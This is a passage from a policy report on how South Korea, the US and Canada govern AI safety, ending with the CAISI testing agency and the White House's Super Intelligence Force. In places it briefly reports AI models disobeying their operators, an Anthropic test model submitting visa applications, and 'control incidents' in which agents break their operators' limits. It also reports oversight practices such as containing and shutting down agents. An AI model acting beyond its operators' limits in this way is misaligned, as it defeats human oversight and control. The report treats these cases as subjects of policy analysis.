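The ministry also asked a study group to improve the act. The group met for about eight months under a professor at Konkuk University, with separate sections for legal scholars, industry and civil society. By September it had begun drafting and was considering AI agents and robots. Its draft, which 박 described in December, corrects inconsistent terms, keeps regulation of general-purpose AI to a minimum and leaves agents under the existing rules.

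Members of parliament introduced nine bills to amend the act between 22 June and 3 August (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. Both would cover the software-flaw and disobedient models better than the current act does. A third would exempt simple edits such as colour correction from labelling, and a fourth would classify systems that assign tasks to workers as high-impact.

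The slow start fits the prediction that a ministry responsible for both promotion and enforcement will neglect safety, but does not prove it. Any regulator would have reason to wait before fining companies for breaking rules they could not understand, and Lee notes that the European Union has also had delays with its AI Act. The stronger evidence is that the promotional half of the law moved faster than the regulatory half. Promotional amendments took effect in January and July, and another passed in October, while the ministry was still deciding what "high-impact" meant.

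### Complaints from industry and civil society

Companies complain mainly that the duties are vague. CCIA (2025), an American trade group for technology firms, argued that the term "AI business" blurs the difference between firms that build a system and those that add it to their own service. ITIF thinks the definition of an AI system is so broad that it could cover statistical models in a spreadsheet. It also objects that a firm can complete all the paperwork for high-impact AI without making its product safer.

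Cost is the other complaint, especially for small firms without lawyers. In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. The survey took place before the final decree came into force and measured confidence rather than expense, so it is weak evidence of what compliance costs, but it shows that the firms were not yet familiar with the rules they had to follow. One member of parliament proposed a delay until 2029.

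The ministry responded with the grace period, the help desk and a promise of "minimum necessary regulation", a phrase from Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. It still finalised the decree largely as drafted, according to MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, so industry got more time but few changes to the duties.

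Civil society groups think the act does too little for people harmed by AI. Lee gives the example of Grok, a chatbot from the American company xAI, which could turn ordinary photographs into sexual images in January 2026. Under the act, a victim could expect little more than a label on the image and a small fine for xAI if the label was missing. A separate law on sexual violence sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for making such images to distribute them, but other laws don't cover every harm. ZDNet Korea reported that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, said in November 2026 that the procedures for deciding liability and compensating victims are inadequate when an AI system acts by itself and causes an accident.

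The ministry has offered these critics less. It kept the grace period's exceptions for deaths and rights violations, required visible labels on deepfakes and gave civil society a section of the study group. The act now also protects "AI-vulnerable groups", defined as people who have difficulty using AI. According to Shin & Kim in May 2026, the draft rules count farmers, job seekers and employees of small firms outside the Seoul region among them. These groups would get a say in policy and better access to AI, but this would not help someone whom a hiring tool has unfairly rejected.

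The next decision is whether to extend the grace period beyond January 2027. The Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, asked for an extension in December because the detailed criteria were still unsettled, according to Electronic Times. The ministry's own delay in finishing the guidelines is now the best argument for delaying enforcement.

Lee recommends higher fines and phased enforcement instead of another general extension. The ministry could begin with the two duties that already carry immediate fines, notifying users in advance and appointing Korean representatives. Neither requires a finished definition of high-impact AI, as long as the ministry at first applies the notice rule only to generative AI. It could also resume investigations at once and postpone only the fines, so that it could find dangerous systems while companies were still learning the rules.

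## Safety groups in advisory committees: the United States and Canada

A safety group inside an advisory committee has no powers over AI companies, unlike South Korea's science ministry, which has such powers but has mostly held back from using them. The group can pick a subject, question experts and draft recommendations, but the full committee has to approve the draft, and the government can then ignore it. NAIAC, the US advisory committee, published enough safety advice between 2023 and 2025 for outsiders to check what happened to it.

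### What the law asks of NAIAC

Section 9414 of title 15 of the U.S. Code ties all thirteen of NAIAC's subjects to the National AI Initiative, the federal programme of AI research, training and coordination. Read strictly, the tenth subject, which mentions safety, therefore concerns that programme and not the models companies build. The twelfth subject is more useful to a safety group because it covers the oversight of AI systems and who is responsible when a system breaks the law.

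The law requires one subcommittee, on law enforcement, whose topics include the security of police data and ways for police to adopt AI without abusing it. The law has this subcommittee advise the president, but NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) requires its advice to go through the full committee. The charter also lets NIST, which runs the committee's administration, create other subcommittees and working groups. A NIST official approves every agenda, attends every meeting and may end meetings early. The committee costs about $750,000 a year to run and takes the time of two staff.

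The law required NAIAC's first report by 1 January 2022, but the committee did not meet until that May and published the report a year later.

### How safety moved between working groups

NAIAC created its Safety, Trust, and Rights working group in its second reorganisation in two years, and no law mentions the group. According to NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024), the committee began with five working groups that followed the statute: Trustworthy AI, Research and Development, Workforce, Competitiveness, and International Collaboration. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report* describes a new structure, planned in June 2023, with nine areas, including the safety of generative AI and "Rights-Respecting AI". By April 2024 the committee had five groups again, one of which covered safety, trust and rights together.

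These changes show the advantage of a group not established by law. NAIAC could take up generative AI within months of it becoming popular, though it could have dropped safety just as quickly. Congress would have had to amend the law to give the law enforcement subcommittee a new subject.

The new group's mandate ranged from workers' rights and privacy to audits and methods for testing AI. Its chairs were Janet Haven of Data & Society, a research institute; Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford University; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer.

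### A response team for AI incidents

NAIAC's *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (October 2023) proposed an AI Lead Rapid Response Team. The Commerce Department would lead it, with support from departments such as Defense or Energy, and the team would work from an existing federally funded centre. The proposal was modelled on a team that the Defense Department's research agency funded in the 1980s to deal with attacks on computers. The agency placed that team in the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and the basic service was running within months.

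The team would record incidents and weaknesses specific to AI, help developers test their systems, recommend solutions and coordinate the response to threats. NAIAC's examples of problems the team would work on included the spread of deepfakes, systems that leak users' information and the effect of AI on financial markets. Some of the work would be classified. The team would have had no power to make a company fix anything.

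There is no sign that the government ever created the response team NAIAC recommended. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up a similar team in November 2023 (*Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*). NAIAC deserves little credit for it, because the institute's researchers had seen the need for one that summer, before the recommendation appeared, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024). In January 2025 NAIAC was still asking for response teams, this time as a global network.

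Part of the idea returned in July 2025, when the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST, including CAISI, to work with industry so that existing incident response teams have standards and equipment for AI. NIST's *AI Incident Response*, a set of slides on the task, proposes two categories of incident: attacks on an AI system, and harm from an AI system's misuse or malfunction. The second would cover a model that disobeys its operators. This work is useful, but it prepares other organisations' teams and does not give the government its own.

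### Reporting harm after release

In November 2023 NAIAC asked the federal government to pilot a system through which developers, organisations that use AI and members of the public could report harm from AI products already in use. American regulators have long collected such reports on medicines, medical devices and aircraft. NAIAC argued that officials cannot regulate advanced models well while they understand the risks so poorly.

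Ho went on to develop the idea at Stanford. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a 2025 paper that Ho co-wrote, set out the choices such a system involves:

- which events people must or may report
- what a report contains
- who has to report, and how soon
- who sees the reports
- what penalties and protections apply

They recommend a legal duty to report only a narrow set of severe events, with voluntary reporting for the rest. A broad or vague duty could discourage companies from taking part or overwhelm officials with poor reports. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) adds that the system would not necessarily need a new agency or a lot of money.

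Two years after the recommendation, the government had not built it. Gailmard and colleagues found that Congress had not yet passed a bill with this kind of reporting, and they regard the AI Action Plan as a first step that falls short of it. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reported in December that there was still no central database of AI incidents, although several research groups wanted one. The OECD's count of AI incidents rose by almost half between April and October of that year.

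Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would burden developers and produce information of little use. He preferred to focus on critical incidents, which is close to what the Stanford researchers propose. A harder objection to answer is that a company's report could be used against it in court. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that supports a database, replied that taking part would help a company show it had acted reasonably. This may be true of a company that fixes the problem, but it does little to reassure one that reports a death the day after it happens. NAIAC's *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023) had already suggested exploring a "safe harbor" for sharing information on adverse events. However, strong protection from lawsuits would probably require an act of Congress,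 and NAIAC mainly advised the president.

### A broad definition of safety

The working group's clearest product was NAIAC's *AI Safety* (2024), which the full committee approved in May after hearing from 15 experts from universities, companies, nonprofits and government in March. The paper's main finding was that safety depends on where and how people use a system as well as on the model itself. For example, a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians with darker skin is unsafe because it makes an error, while a language model that writes convincing scam emails is unsafe even though it works as designed.

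The committee thought that research lagged in both areas. Only about 2% of AI research concerned safety, and 86% of the generative AI evaluations in one survey measured what systems can do rather than how people interact with them or how they affect society. The committee called the evidence for catastrophic risks "for now, largely speculative", but that judgement has become harder to defend since Claude Mythos began finding serious software flaws.

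The first recommendation was that the US AI Safety Institute should take a broad view of safety, covering immediate and distant risks, simple decision-making software as well as frontier models, and social effects as well as technical faults. The second was that the government should fund more safety research through NIST, the institute and other science agencies.

A year later, the government acted against NAIAC's argument by renaming the institute CAISI and narrowing its focus. It was not required to respond to the argument first.

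### What NAIAC counted as success

NAIAC had a better record by its own count. Its *Year-Two Insights Report* lists nine pieces of advice from its first year alongside matching actions by the Biden administration, most of them in the executive order of October 2023. The actions include a chief AI officer in each agency, a White House council on AI and wider use of NIST's guidance on managing AI risk. NAIAC may not have caused any of them, since other people were asking for many of the same things.

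The report overstates the effect of the December 2023 recommendation to set up an AI Safety Institute by marking it as "implemented by the White House". NIST had launched the institute the month before.

Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending much of what NAIAC had counted. But GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, lists the chief AI officers among the requirements still in force that July. These officers manage risk but also promote the use of AI in their agencies, which may help to explain why a new administration with different priorities kept them.

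### A new president and an empty calendar

Eight days after Trump's inauguration, NAIAC approved a draft report for the new administration. It had adapted its arguments to the administration, with footnotes linking its priorities to orders from Trump's first term. None of the report's ten subjects had "safety" in its title. The report covered safety under the eighth subject, AI governance, as a condition of American leadership in innovation. The committee argued that investors and customers would hold back from AI they could not trust. It asked the government to publish baselines for the security of models and to give the AI Safety Institute far more than its budget of about $10 million.

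In FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025), Miriam Vogel, the committee's chair, called the draft the start of a dialogue, but there is little public evidence that one followed. When NIST updated its *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page in July 2026, the committee had no meetings scheduled, although its charter calls for at least two a year. NIST was still inviting nominations and said that members might also advise on topics in the AI Action Plan. People had to write to NIST to find out who the current members were.

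Some members of the National AI Advisory Committee may have been appointed under the previous administration. The Biden administration appointed four members in September 2024 for three-year terms, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Names New National AI Advisory Committee Members* (2024). But the commerce secretary can dismiss any member at will.

NAIAC's legal basis has at least kept it in existence. Most federal advisory committees lapse after two years unless the government renews them, but Congress exempted NAIAC from that rule. The Trump administration has closed or suspended more than 100 committees, according to NPR's *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (2026). One was a group at the General Services Administration, the agency that handles much federal purchasing. The group had started to study the responsible use of AI in government around October 2024, and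 its members learned by email the following February that it had been shut down, The Fulcrum reported.

The law does much less to make the committee do its work. NAIAC has to report only once every three years, so after publishing its second annual report in May 2024, it could publish nothing until May 2027 without missing a deadline.

### Members from AI companies

Of NAIAC's 23 members in May 2024, 11 worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Anthropic. Another ran BSA, a trade association for software firms. Four company employees and only two outsiders, Haven and Ho, helped prepare *AI Safety*.

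The group still gave advice that companies might dislike, since a broad definition of safety exposes more of their products to scrutiny. But none of the three recommendations would have required companies to do anything. The response team was to rely on a mix of "voluntary commitments and incentives", and the reporting pilot would have let companies report harm without requiring them to.

The law enforcement subcommittee, two of whose ten members worked for companies, was blunter. It recommended that the government require public policies on the use of high-risk AI and narrow the exceptions that let agencies leave systems out of their public inventories. Its membership may explain the difference, but another possible reason is that the president can give orders to federal police agencies, whereas new duties for private companies usually need a law.

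Expertise in frontier AI is largely found in companies, which is the usual argument for having company members. A committee of outsiders only might recommend tests that nobody knows how to run. The statute also lists companies among the places members should come from. But NAIAC could hear company experts without giving them a vote. At its March 2024 hearing, it took evidence from staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and none of them voted on the findings.

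Company members also brought less information than one might expect from their job titles. NAIAC had no right to see a developer's test results, and an employee is unlikely to share them with a committee that includes competitors. Members who serve as individual experts must file financial disclosures every year, and a member with a conflict of interest does not count towards the quorum on that subject. The disclosures are confidential, so the public must rely on NIST to identify conflicts.

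### Canada's task force

Canada's AI Strategy Task Force had a single task and a short deadline. Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, ran a public consultation alongside it during October 2025. Most of the consultation's eight themes concerned promoting AI, in areas such as research, adoption, investment and infrastructure, and one concerned building safe AI systems and public trust in AI.

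Three people worked on that theme. Mary Wells was dean of engineering at the University of Waterloo, and Taylor Owen ran a centre on media, technology and democracy at McGill University. Joelle Pineau was chief AI officer at Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, and had briefed NAIAC in 2023 while working for Meta. Security was a separate theme, whose members included Sam Ramadori of LawZero, a nonprofit that researches AI safety.

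A minister who was about to write a strategy had asked for the task force's advice, an advantage that NAIAC often lacked. But the task force had only a month. NAIAC's working group needed about two months to turn one hearing into findings, even though its members had already worked together for nearly two years. A one-month deadline favours people who already have proposals ready, and in AI policy these are often companies and established institutes.

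The task force's members can still publicly criticise the finished strategy for neglecting safety, but they no longer speak as government advisers and have no role in checking whether ministries carry it out. A standing group is better placed to do that. The industry ministry set one up in early 2025, the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but it too can only advise.

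### The seven questions

| Question | NAIAC's Safety, Trust, and Rights working group | Safety theme of Canada's task force |
|---|---|---|
| How hard is it to abolish? | Easy: only NAIAC itself and its law enforcement subcommittee have legal protection | It ended once the strategy was out |
| Whom does it report to? | The full committee, which advises the president | The minister responsible for AI |
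| Can it see inside companies? | No | No known power |
| Must anyone respond? | No | No known duty |
| Does it publish? | Only with the full committee's approval | No known duty |
| What money and staff does it have? | A share of NAIAC's $750,000 and two staff | No known budget of its own |
| Who chooses the head? | The commerce secretary appoints and can dismiss every NAIAC member | The minister chose the task force's members |

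Congress could change some of the American arrangements if it renews the National AI Initiative Act, the law behind NAIAC. A House subcommittee held a hearing in January 2026 to prepare for the renewal, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). A new version could require a safety subcommittee and oblige the White House to answer its recommendations in writing. The duty to answer would matter more, because legal protection alone doesn't keep a subcommittee active. The law enforcement subcommittee has had that protection from the start, yet in July 2026 its parent committee had no meetings in its calendar.

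## The US institute that tests models but cannot bind anyone

Unlike NAIAC, CAISI has full-time researchers and can test models before their release, but neither body can make a company or another part of government act on its findings. In 2026 the US government had to decide whether several unusually capable models were safe to release, and those decisions show how much influence an institute can have through expertise alone.

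### CAISI's published tasks

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research. It lists six tasks, which the table sorts by main purpose.

| Task | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| Write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards | Standards |
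| Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests for national security risks | Testing |
| Develop test methods and run tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Testing |
| Compare American and adversaries' systems, and track the use of foreign AI and the state of international competition | Intelligence on foreign models |
| Look for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Intelligence on foreign models |
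| Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and ensure US dominance of international standards | Promotion |

The standards work produces guidance that companies do not have to follow. In November 2026, for example, CAISI asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on a draft about "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using an AI system (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). Officials need to measure uplift well to know whether a model would help a novice build a weapon or would only repeat what is in a library book.

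Two of the six tasks of CAISI, a former safety institute, concern foreign models. CAISI reported in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that the Chinese developer's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. A later evaluation put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

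The last task gives CAISI a small dual mandate of its own. Suppose its researchers find that an American model gives real help to someone planning a chemical attack. If they publish the finding, a foreign government could cite it as a reason for stricter rules on American models, and CAISI must oppose those rules if it considers them unnecessary. A report on the weaknesses of a Chinese model creates no such problem and may help American sales. The task does not require CAISI to hide anything, but it gives the centre's leaders a reason to prefer publishing weaknesses in Chinese models over weaknesses in American ones.

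### Inside NIST and the Commerce Department

NIST develops standards and measurement methods and mostly leaves regulation to other agencies. This makes it well suited to voluntary testing, because a company can show NIST a model without worrying that the agency will fine it.

The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, has a much stronger interest in growth. Its primary mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities", according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The department also runs export controls, which can stop a company from supplying technology to foreigners. The researchers who test frontier models therefore work in the same department as the officials who can restrict those models, but have no authority over those officials.

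CAISI may gain some leverage from government purchasing. According to NIST, it has an agreement with the General Services Administration to help evaluate AI systems that federal agencies are considering buying. But it would have little leverage over a developer that earns most of its money elsewhere.

### Agreements with developers and other agencies

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to testing in 2024, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the first two to fit the new administration's priorities (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before public release, test them again afterwards and do related research. Later that month the department removed the section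 of its website about the three new agreements without explanation, Transformer reported.

The agreements seem to give CAISI real access. In tests published in July, it used closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do without refusing. Ordinary customers cannot do this. Such tests matter because thieves or clever users may find ways round the safeguards.

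CAISI also chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes its launch in November 2024 with members from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. The agencies develop tests together, assess risks to national security, and try to make models misbehave.

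The TRAINS task force lets CAISI draw on experts at other agencies without hiring them. A CAISI researcher may know how to get a model to answer questions about nuclear weapons but not whether the answers are right, and a physicist at a national laboratory can check them. The task force does not give CAISI any say over what the other agencies do with the results.

### The June order and classified testing

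In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI, and Chris Fall took over. Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". The government could have kept Burns out of decisions about Anthropic, which would have met the fair objection to letting someone test a former employer's models.

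The White House then gave the leading role in testing models' hacking abilities to other agencies. President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had raised concerns (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR). Some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Both the May draft and the final order ruled out mandatory approval (Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The final order cut the time allowed for voluntary review from 90 days to 30 (Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026)).

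Section 3 of the order, which the White House published on 2 June, calls for "a classified benchmarking process" to measure advanced hacking abilities. The Treasury secretary, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to set it up. They had to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, but the order does not mention CAISI. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to be "covered frontier models". The list of officials to consult on that decision includes no one from NIST or the Commerce Department.

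Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other "trusted partners". They can also work with officials to choose partners to get the model early to protect important computer systems.

It makes sense to classify tests of hacking ability. The NSA knows which attacks work against real targets, and a published test might teach attackers something or let developers train their models to pass it. But the order covers only cyber abilities, so it gives no reason to classify CAISI's work on safeguards or other risks. Secrecy also stops outsiders from checking whether the NSA has set its threshold too high.

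The administration finished the rules of the voluntary system by the 1 August deadline and briefed selected companies on them days later, but had no plans to publish them (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies that were not briefed could face a complicated choice about whether to take part.

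### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

The decisions about Anthropic's models are the best test of CAISI's influence. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Mythos and on Fable, a publicly released version with more safeguards. The government also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

CAISI played a part in these events, though apparently a small one. Transformer reports that Fall was briefed on the Anthropic model's technical capabilities and that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, while the president's advisers and several business leaders competed to influence it. Politico named seven officials who weighed in on the first response to Mythos, none of them from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration the following Monday, but Treasury Secretary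 Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles were the ones who pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

This account relies partly on anonymous sources, and outsiders cannot know what Fall told people in private. A test result might have persuaded Bessent or Wiles without anyone crediting CAISI. But Anthropic faced the controls despite a good result, and no known CAISI finding set the conditions for lifting them. The companies' safety documents for Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 list several weaknesses found by UK AISI but none by CAISI.

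The episode also shows that the United States can block a model without a licensing law. Export controls gave the government that power, but nobody had said in advance which test results would trigger them, so Anthropic could not have known what its model had to pass.

### The pause in publishing

A week after the June order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while the government implemented the order. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. CAISI was expected to keep testing internally.

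Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser asking them to let CAISI publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued mainly on grounds of competition, saying that published findings help American researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. He also supported the NSA's involvement and wanted it to work with CAISI.

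CAISI had resumed publishing by 17 July, 17 days after Budd's letter, though there is no evidence that the letter prompted this. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Its general abilities were similar to those of an OpenAI model from December 2025, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks.

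Six days later, NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The two institutes had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

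Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model by 27 July, so the institutes' assessment gave defenders at least a few days' warning. CAISI later assessed another Chinese model, GLM-5.3.

The reported stop therefore either was temporary or never applied to Chinese models. All three models that CAISI has publicly assessed since June are Chinese, as one might expect given its task of protecting American companies abroad. A more innocent explanation is that Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to test, while American companies share theirs in confidence and might stop if CAISI published the results. Either way, the public learns less from CAISI about American models, even though CAISI can examine them more closely.

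### Budget and bills

CAISI has about $15 million for 2026. Congress provided $10 million, and the other $5 million is half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. UK AISI has almost six times as much. Without more money, CAISI would struggle to test every important model, no matter how much authority it had.

No statute sets the institute's tasks, so a commerce secretary can change them, as Lutnick did in 2025. The June 2026 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* would change that by establishing a Center for AI Security and Innovation at NIST. It would authorise $20 million a year for the centre, though Congress would still have to provide the money. The centre could hire up to 15 experts on higher salaries than usual.

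The bill's most useful provision might be the one that guarantees the centre a place in discussions. Whenever the president's office convened agencies to discuss AI policy, it would have to include the centre's director, who could also send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. Under that rule, the officials who discussed Mythos would have had to include CAISI in any formal meeting, but they could still have ignored its advice, because the bill gives the director no regulatory or enforcement power.

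The director would decide whether to publish results but would need a developer's consent to reveal information it had supplied. No government body could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. These protections should make companies more willing to share, but if a company gave the centre evidence that its own model was dangerous, the government might be unable to use that evidence to restrict the model.

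The bill would remove the most obvious conflict in CAISI's present mandate, because its list of duties does not include opposing foreign regulation. The centre would keep a milder promotional role, since it would have to "ensure continued leadership" in AI research, development and evaluation. The law would expire after five years.

The House Science Committee took up the bill in the last week of June. Members wanted to add more money, but a procedural rule kept them from going above $20 million. The bill had gone no further by July, and if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

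A more ambitious proposal, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and move CAISI out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would license private organisations to audit AI models. Frontier companies would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted the bill but had not introduced it by July. Its limits on state AI laws, which most Democrats considered too broad, almost ended its chances in this Congress, so Obernolte and Trahan have tried to pass parts of it separately.

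Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, Defense or State Department, because the Commerce Department's mission to promote growth could conflict with safety. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience with dangerous technology. But these departments have interests of their own, and the Defense Department in particular wants to use powerful models as well as guard against them. The AI Security and Innovation Act would allow, but not require, the commerce secretary to study moving CAISI within the Commerce Department. Moving CAISI would do little for its influence if the White House continued to make the important decisions without it.

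### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House body for making those decisions. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026).

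The task force must coordinate federal policy to keep the United States ahead in AI. It also manages the government's contact with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of important infrastructure. This makes it a promotional body with safety tasks, much like South Korea's committee. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and Sacks among the other members, and names nobody who works at the Commerce Department.

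The force must report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, instead counts from the first official meeting on 15 October, when the force adopted its charter, which would move the deadline to 12 February.

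At that meeting the force asked the president's science advisers to write a separate report on AI risk. It will cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", which should include models that disobey their operators. The members did not discuss new laws or rules.

Within the force, Clayton and Cairncross run a group on the accord that AI companies signed with Trump, while Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems. The first case it dealt with was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", but announced no penalty.

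Clayton may also let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a self-regulatory body for stockbrokers that can fine its members or bar them from the industry. An AI version without such powers or government supervision would add little to what companies already promise.

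### The accord and CAISI's role

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The one-page document asks for "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It also mentions possible future laws or regulations. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

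*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. They may still have some legal weight, because the FTC has often treated broken public promises, especially about privacy, as deceptive business practices. But it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise as general as "auditing".

The accord and CAISI's testing agreements do not cover exactly the same companies. Microsoft agreed to testing but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia are among the accord's six signatories but not among the five companies with announced testing agreements. If the working group made government testing one of the accord's layers of control, CAISI would be the obvious body to carry it out. For now, neither the accord nor the force's published plans gives CAISI a formal role.

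In October, CAISI joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents (NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026)). They include monitoring agents for unexpected activity, shutting down unwanted activity, checking that an agent is properly contained before restarting it, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

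The document defines a "control incident" as a significant action in which an agent breaks its operator's limits or security measures when neither the operator nor an attacker told it to. This definition plainly covers American models that disobey American companies, while CAISI's task list does not clearly cover them. CAISI can evidently work on safety in the strict sense when the White House is worried about it, even if its published tasks have not changed.

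### The seven questions

| Question | CAISI | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|
| How hard is it to abolish? | Easy: it has no statute of its own | Easy: the president can end it |
| Whom does it report to? | NIST and the commerce secretary | The president and the White House chief of staff |
| Can it see inside companies? | Yes, where they agree to it | No known power of its own; it is building a reporting system |
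| Must anyone respond? | No | No known duty |
| Does it publish? | Yes, but officials reportedly paused its model reviews in June | It must write a report; no known duty to publish it |
| What money and staff does it have? | About $15 million in 2026 and its own researchers | No known budget of its own |
| Who chooses the head? | The White House overrode the choice in April | The president |

CAISI knows more about the models than the force does, but the force has more access to the president, and its leaders also run agencies with legal powers, such as the FTC, which can investigate companies. Requiring the force to ask CAISI for evidence before making a decision, and to respond to that evidence in writing, would give CAISI's findings a formal role in the force's decisions. Without that requirement, CAISI's influence depends on whether Clayton or one of his colleagues chooses to consult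 it.

### Should testing remain voluntary?

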